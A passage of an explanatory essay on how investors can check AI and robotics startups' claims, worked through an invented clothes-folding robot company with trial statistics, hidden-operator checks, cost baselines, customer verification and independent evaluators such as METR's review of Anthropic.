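| 3. Run enough trials | A few days | Lucky streaks | Rare failures |
| 4. Look for hidden people | Two weeks, mostly waiting | Workers doing the product's job | A large night shift, forged records |
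| 5. Check who controls a robot | A few days with a robotics engineer | Teleoperation, editing, a robot that works in only one room | Parts that wear out after months |
| 6. Build a cheap baseline | Two or three days of an engineer's time | Products that add little to public models | Advantages that appear only at scale |
| 7. Check customers, contracts and cash | Two weeks with an accountant | Invented customers and sales | Customers who will leave next year |

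Phone calls to customers belong to the last step but cost nothing, so she should make them on the first day.

Larkfold, an invented company, makes robots that unpack clothes returned to online shops, check them for damage, fold them and bag them. The founder has shown an investor a robot processing twelve shirts in a row. The founder says it handles 95% of returns on its own, and he wants $20 million.

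### Turn the claim into numbers

A testable claim specifies the task, the conditions, the success rate, how much people help and what each job costs. "95% of returns" gives only a success rate, so the investor asks about the rest. It turns out that the robot sets aside one garment in five for a person because it doesn't recognise the type, and that the 95% applies only to the others. The claim for all returns is therefore

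80% × 95% = 76%

The founder hasn't necessarily lied, since he may not think of the garments set aside as failures. He and the investor agree in writing on what counts as a success. The robot must correctly mark the garment as damaged or undamaged, then fold and bag it within three minutes, without anyone touching the garment or steering the robot. He could still lie, but she could catch him much more easily.

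An investor should also talk to the people who built the product. *Detecting AI Vaporware* (Beaudoin and Krause, 2025), a guide for companies that buy AI, recommends this and suggests asking for a live demonstration if the company offers a recording. *Venture Investors* (Sweet, 2025) advises asking for test results over time and a detailed account of the product's worst failure, because every real AI system has had one. Sweet sells this kind of advice, but these things are easy to ask for, and the answers can expose founders who don't understand their own product. They won't expose a good engineer who can talk convincingly about a product that doesn't work.

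### Bring tasks the company hasn't seen

The investor buys 100 second-hand garments, 60 of them shirts and T-shirts, roughly the mix that online shops get back. She cuts or stains 40 of the 100 and keeps everything in sealed bags until the robot is running. Larkfold knows only that she will bring adult clothing. If she brought wedding dresses and wetsuits, the robot might fail, but she would learn little about how it handles ordinary returns.

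With software, it is tempting to rely on a published benchmark, because somebody else has already written the tasks. But a model may have seen the answers in training. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, uses a set of programming tasks called HCAST. About 34% of them have public solutions, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which adds that METR acknowledges this. Suppose a model solves 90% of the tasks it has seen and 40% of the rest. Its score would be

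34% × 90% + 66% × 40% ≈ 57%

and a customer with new problems would get 40%.

A company can record even the private tasks an investor sends to its servers, so she should use each task only once. If Larkfold asks for a second attempt next month, she needs another 100 garments.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a product works a fraction R of the time. The chance that it succeeds n times in a row is Rⁿ. A common way to judge a perfect record is to find the value of R at which such a streak would happen only 5% of the time:

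95% lower bound on reliability = 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Dividing three by the number of trials without a failure gives a quick estimate of the highest plausible failure rate, which is about 10% after 30 trials. A product that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 30.

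A perfect score in ten trials is less reassuring if the investor tests many companies. If 20 companies each had a product that worked 74% of the time, on average about one of them would still pass all ten trials.

It is better to run a fixed number of trials and calculate a range for the true success rate than to insist on a perfect record. A product that works 99% of the time has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 trials. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a robotics paper that ran ten trials of each method on each task, lists the range for every possible result. Seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 40% to 89%. *RoboLab* (2026), a set of simulated robot tests, also uses ten trials per task but warns against reading much into the result for any single task. It recommends at least 100 trials, which narrow the range to about ten percentage points either side.

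Larkfold's robot succeeds with 74 of the 100 garments, so its true success rate is probably between 65% and 82%. This is consistent with the corrected claim of 76%, but not with the claim of 95% for all returns. The robot handles 57 of the 60 shirts and T-shirts but only 17 of the 40 other garments, failing mostly on knitwear and long dresses. The demonstration used twelve shirts, so it was valid evidence only of how the robot handles shirts.

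These calculations assume that the trials are independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that robot trials often share a setup or an operator, or run back to back. A hundred attempts on one table under one lamp might provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent trials, so the investor spreads hers over two days and moves the table.

Rare failures take many trials to detect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a safety test with 313 prompts will miss a harmful behavior 73% of the time if the model does it once in a thousand attempts. The same arithmetic applies to an assistant that occasionally pays the wrong person. Few investors will run the roughly 3,000 trials needed to rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand, so they should ask what a failure would cost and who would pay for it.

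Testing can sometimes stop early. *Physical AI* describes a method for comparing two robot systems that uses up to 32% fewer trials, but the stopping rule must be fixed in advance. An investor who stops whenever the results look good introduces the same bias as a company that shows only its best take.

### Look for hidden people

Fresh tasks and many trials won't expose hidden workers. But people are slower than software, they need sleep, and somebody has to pay them.

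Nate allegedly had staff rush through investors' orders, so test orders should come from people the company can't connect with the investor. A friend of a friend can open an account and use their own card and address. The investor can ask the founder to agree to test orders over the next two weeks, without telling him which orders are the investor's or when they will arrive, and treat any objection as a reason for doubt.

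Some test orders should arrive at four in the morning or on a public holiday, and some in a burst. Ten hidden workers who each take four minutes per order would need 40 minutes to clear 100 orders that arrive at once, while software with enough computing power would take about as long as it does for one. Real software can also slow down under a heavy load, so a delay is a reason to check the logs but doesn't prove that people are doing the work. A contractor with several hundred people on shift might pass the test.

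Raw logs show what happened at each step of an order and when. Sweet warns that AI can now produce convincing fake project records, so bills from other companies are better evidence. If software filled 10,000 orders last month and each needed 30 cents of computing, the computing bill should be about $3,000. If that bill was only $200 and a staffing agency charged $40,000, people were probably filling the orders.

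Larkfold's investor buys clothes from a shop that uses the robots and has friends return them. The shop later tells her how the robots handled each one, and the results match those from her test. This rules out special treatment for her own garments.

According to the test logs, an operator in another building briefly steered the robot's hand in nine of the 74 successes. The founder says an engineer left the assistance mode on by mistake. That may be true, but those nine don't count as successes under the written definition. The robot managed 65 garments unaided, which puts its true success rate between 55% and 74%. On shirts and T-shirts, it managed 54 of 60.

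She then looks at the bills. Larkfold pays an agency $6,000 a month for operators at $8 an hour, which buys 750 hours. Its four robots at the shop's warehouse ran for 2,600 hours, so operators were working for about 29% of that time. This roughly fits a robot that needs help with 35% of garments. A bill for 2,600 hours would have suggested that each robot had its own full-time operator.

### Check who is controlling the robot

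An investor judging a robot by video should ask for uncut footage at normal speed, since a five-minute chore takes only 75 seconds when played at four times normal speed. She should also ask for a written statement of whether anyone steered, restarted or corrected the robot, because she can't infer anything from a missing label. A false statement would at least be specific enough to use against the company.

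An investor who visits in person can run all the company's robots at once, since two people could secretly control one robot easily but not six. She can also have an engineer cut a robot's network connection to test for remote control. Some autonomous robots would stop working too, because their AI model runs on a distant server. For those, the engineer can block all traffic except to that server, but he then has to confirm that nobody is controlling the robot through it.

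The robot should also work somewhere its makers haven't prepared. Larkfold's investor has one brought to a rented room with different lighting and a lower table, where a technician spends four hours setting it up. It then handles 24 of 30 new shirts, or 80%, compared with 90% at Larkfold. A drop that small could easily be chance. The investor counts six failures, including two shirts on which the technician had to reach in and free a caught sleeve. A presenter might have called those two successes, so somebody outside the company should count the interventions. The setup time matters too, because Larkfold will have to pay for a similar visit whenever it installs a robot.

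### Compare the product with something cheap

A product can work as the founder says and still be little better than what anybody could build. Beaudoin and Krause suggest asking whether the product depends on a connection to another company's model. If it does, the investor can hire an engineer for two or three days to build a rough competitor on a public model, then test both products on the same tasks.

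Larkfold says it has its own AI for spotting damage. The system found 36 of the 40 cuts and stains, and a public model shown photographs of the same clothes found 35. The investor can't conclude from this that Larkfold's system is better. *Physical AI* calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each system. With 20 trials each, even an 18-percentage-point lead leaves more than a one-in-ten chance that the worse system came out ahead, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026). If Larkfold wants her to pay extra for its damage detection, it needs to show a lead of more than one cut or stain.

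The baseline for folding is a person. Suppose a worker costs 60 cents per garment, a robot costs 25 cents, and a worker has to redo whatever the robot can't manage. Then the total cost per garment is

at the advertised 95%: 25 + 5% × 60 = 28 cents

at the measured 65%: 25 + 35% × 60 = 46 cents

on shirts and T-shirts only, at 90%: 25 + 10% × 60 = 31 cents

The robot saves 14 cents a garment on ordinary returns, less than half the 32 cents that the founder's figure implied. If Larkfold took only shirts and T-shirts, it would save 29 cents on each. This gives the investor a reason to back a smaller business than the one the founder described.

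### Check customers, contracts and cash

None of these tests would catch an invented customer. Theranos's investors could have learned what Pfizer really thought with one phone call. An investor should look up the customer's phone number herself, because a founder who invents a customer can also have a friend pose as one.

Larkfold's slides list three customers and $900,000 a year in contracts. One shop confirms that it pays $25,000 a month. The manager at another says its trial is free, and the third returned its robot in the spring. The contracts actually bring in $300,000 a year.

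She also gets bank statements directly from the bank and, with iLearningEngines in mind, asks where customers' money came from. She checks the cancellation terms of contracts, because a "three-year agreement" that the shop can cancel with 30 days' notice is worth much less than it sounds.

### How can anybody verify a secret?

An investor can follow most of this procedure without learning how the product works. But some claims can't be tested from outside, such as a claim by Larkfold that its robot's hand will cost only $400 to make. For those, the investor and the company can appoint an independent evaluator, who signs a confidentiality agreement, examines the secret details and reports only the conclusion.

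The evaluator needs to know the subject and have no stake in the result. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the requirements for Anthropic's own evaluators, and says they shouldn't hold shares in the company they are evaluating. For Larkfold, a robotics engineer would be suitable if the investor pays him a fixed fee regardless of what he finds.

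In 2026, METR did a much larger evaluation of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about 27 weeks of one person's time, compared with the roughly two weeks reported by technology investors in the survey by Gompers and colleagues.

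In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. Readers can't check how METR reached this estimate because, as METR discloses, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check.

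Private access still made a difference. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR saw the private version of that report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds. An outsider with only the public report could not have made as strong a case for this.

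An investor might copy this arrangement but would want to change parts of it. METR worked from records and interviews, and ran no new tasks on the unreleased models because it didn't ask to use them. Anthropic could refuse requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other work. METR also noted that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the work.

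People who want to know about AI progress disagree about whether the bargain was worth it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued in September, before METR published its findings, that safety standards can't rest on expert judgement that others can't inspect. Cotra works for METR but was writing in a personal capacity. An investor in Larkfold can judge its results more easily because people mostly agree on what a folded shirt looks like.

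An investor should pay particular attention to who controls publication. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could have vetoed an earlier METR review, although it removed nothing. If a company can suppress unfavorable reports, outsiders will mostly see favorable ones. In the November assessment, METR at least had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence.

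An evaluator's reasons can also be more useful than its verdict. METR (2026) reviewed a report that Anthropic had published in February and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion that one type of risk was very low, but said that the report's own evidence didn't establish it.

### Two governments and an undisclosed discovery

In December 2026, American agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. The agencies published no details but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", but would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency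 confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

This is much better evidence than a guest's reaction to a closed-door demo, because the agencies employ people who can judge such work and don't depend on the companies raising money. America's National Security Agency also told the operators of its most sensitive networks to speed up their move to newer encryption, an expensive change that agencies rarely ask for on the basis of a presentation alone.

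However, Whitehouse said that Britain had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He didn't say whether British experts had checked it themselves, so the two confirmations may amount to little more than one. An investor also can't learn from a spy agency's confirmation how much of the work the AI did, what it cost or whether a company could do it again, and she would need to know all of that to value the company.

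Somebody who claims to have broken a code can sometimes prove it without explaining how. The verifier encrypts a message of her own with a new key, hands over the result and checks whether the claimant can recover the message. This test only works if the attack is practical. Many discoveries in cryptography speed up an attack but leave it far too slow to carry out, so an expert has to read the argument to verify the claim.

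### Proofs that a machine can check

If the secret is a mathematical proof, a computer can check it. The company writes the proof for a proof-checking program such as Lean, and an evaluator runs the program on his own machine. The investor reads only the statement of the theorem and the result of the check. She still needs a mathematician to confirm that the theorem means what the company says, since a correct proof of a trivial theorem would also pass.

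A related method could help investors check for hidden workers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a company commits to a particular AI model and attaches a cryptographic proof to each answer. The proof shows that the answer came from that model and not from a cheaper one or an intruder. It would also rule out a person typing the answer in the model's place. A person could still write the answer into the prompt and have the model repeat it, so the investor needs to see the full prompt.

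The proofs are expensive. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times. If costs rose in proportion, a test that normally costs $50 in computing would cost between $3,500 and $4,750. That is too much for everyday use but not for a $20 million decision. The proof would show which model produced the answer, but not whether the answer was right.

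### Pay when it works

If nobody can verify the claim yet, the investor can pay in stages. The contract should describe the test that triggers the second payment, including who picks the tasks and who scores the results.

Suppose Larkfold gets $5 million now and the other $15 million if its robot handles at least 90 of 100 fresh garments of all kinds without help. A robot that succeeds on 95% of garments would have about a 99% chance of passing, one that succeeds on 85% would have about a 10% chance, and one that succeeds on 80% would have less than a 1% chance. But if the company could retake the test every month for a year, the 85% robot would have roughly a 70% chance of passing at least once, so the contract should also limit the number of attempts.

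### What if the founder refuses?

Sweet considers it a warning sign when a company won't show technical details even under a confidentiality agreement or in a supervised setting. He thinks founders with something special are usually desperate to show it off. Many are, but some have real secrets to protect, and a founder with several investment offers may simply not want an outsider running tests in his laboratory.

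An investor can check whether a founder is refusing a test to protect secrets by proposing one that reveals less. She might offer to hold it in the company's own building, let its staff run the robot, leave her phone at the door and report the results to nobody. If the founder turns down even the versions that reveal nothing about the design, secrecy does little to explain the refusal.

A company's refusal to be tested should worry an investor less in a boom. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the product is real. If 20% of real companies and 80% of shams would refuse a mild test, a refusal should lower her estimate to about 10%. In a boom, when other funds will invest without a test, perhaps 60% of real companies would refuse too. A refusal should then lower her estimate only to about 24%.

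The whole procedure might cost Larkfold's investor $40,000, or 0.2% of the $20 million. The few weeks it takes are a bigger problem, since a rival could take the deal in that time. Several steps can run at the same time, and the written claim, the bag of garments and the phone calls need only a day or two. Somebody investing $50,000 of her own money should probably do only those three.

### A product can pass and the business still fail

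Passing the test shows that the product could do certain tasks at the time. The Segway would have passed easily. Larkfold's robot might fold shirts perfectly for two weeks but wear out its fingers in six months, or shops might prefer to sell returned clothes in bulk. Sweet says that getting from a trial to full use often takes three to six times as long as founders expect, which is long enough for a young company to run out of money.

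A product built on somebody else's model can also fail if the model's owner adds similar features. Beaudoin and Krause describe companies that built on OpenAI's models and dissolved when OpenAI did this. The quick baseline gives some warning of this risk, because if an engineer can nearly match the product in three days, a large competitor could do much better.

A company whose product fails a test can still be a good investment, as Devin's maker has shown. Its early investors would have learned from a test in 2024 that they were paying for what Devin might become. Investors in a neolab without a product are also paying for what it might become, and can test only whatever early results the lab has. They can still ask the founders to say now which result, by which date, would show that the idea isn't working.
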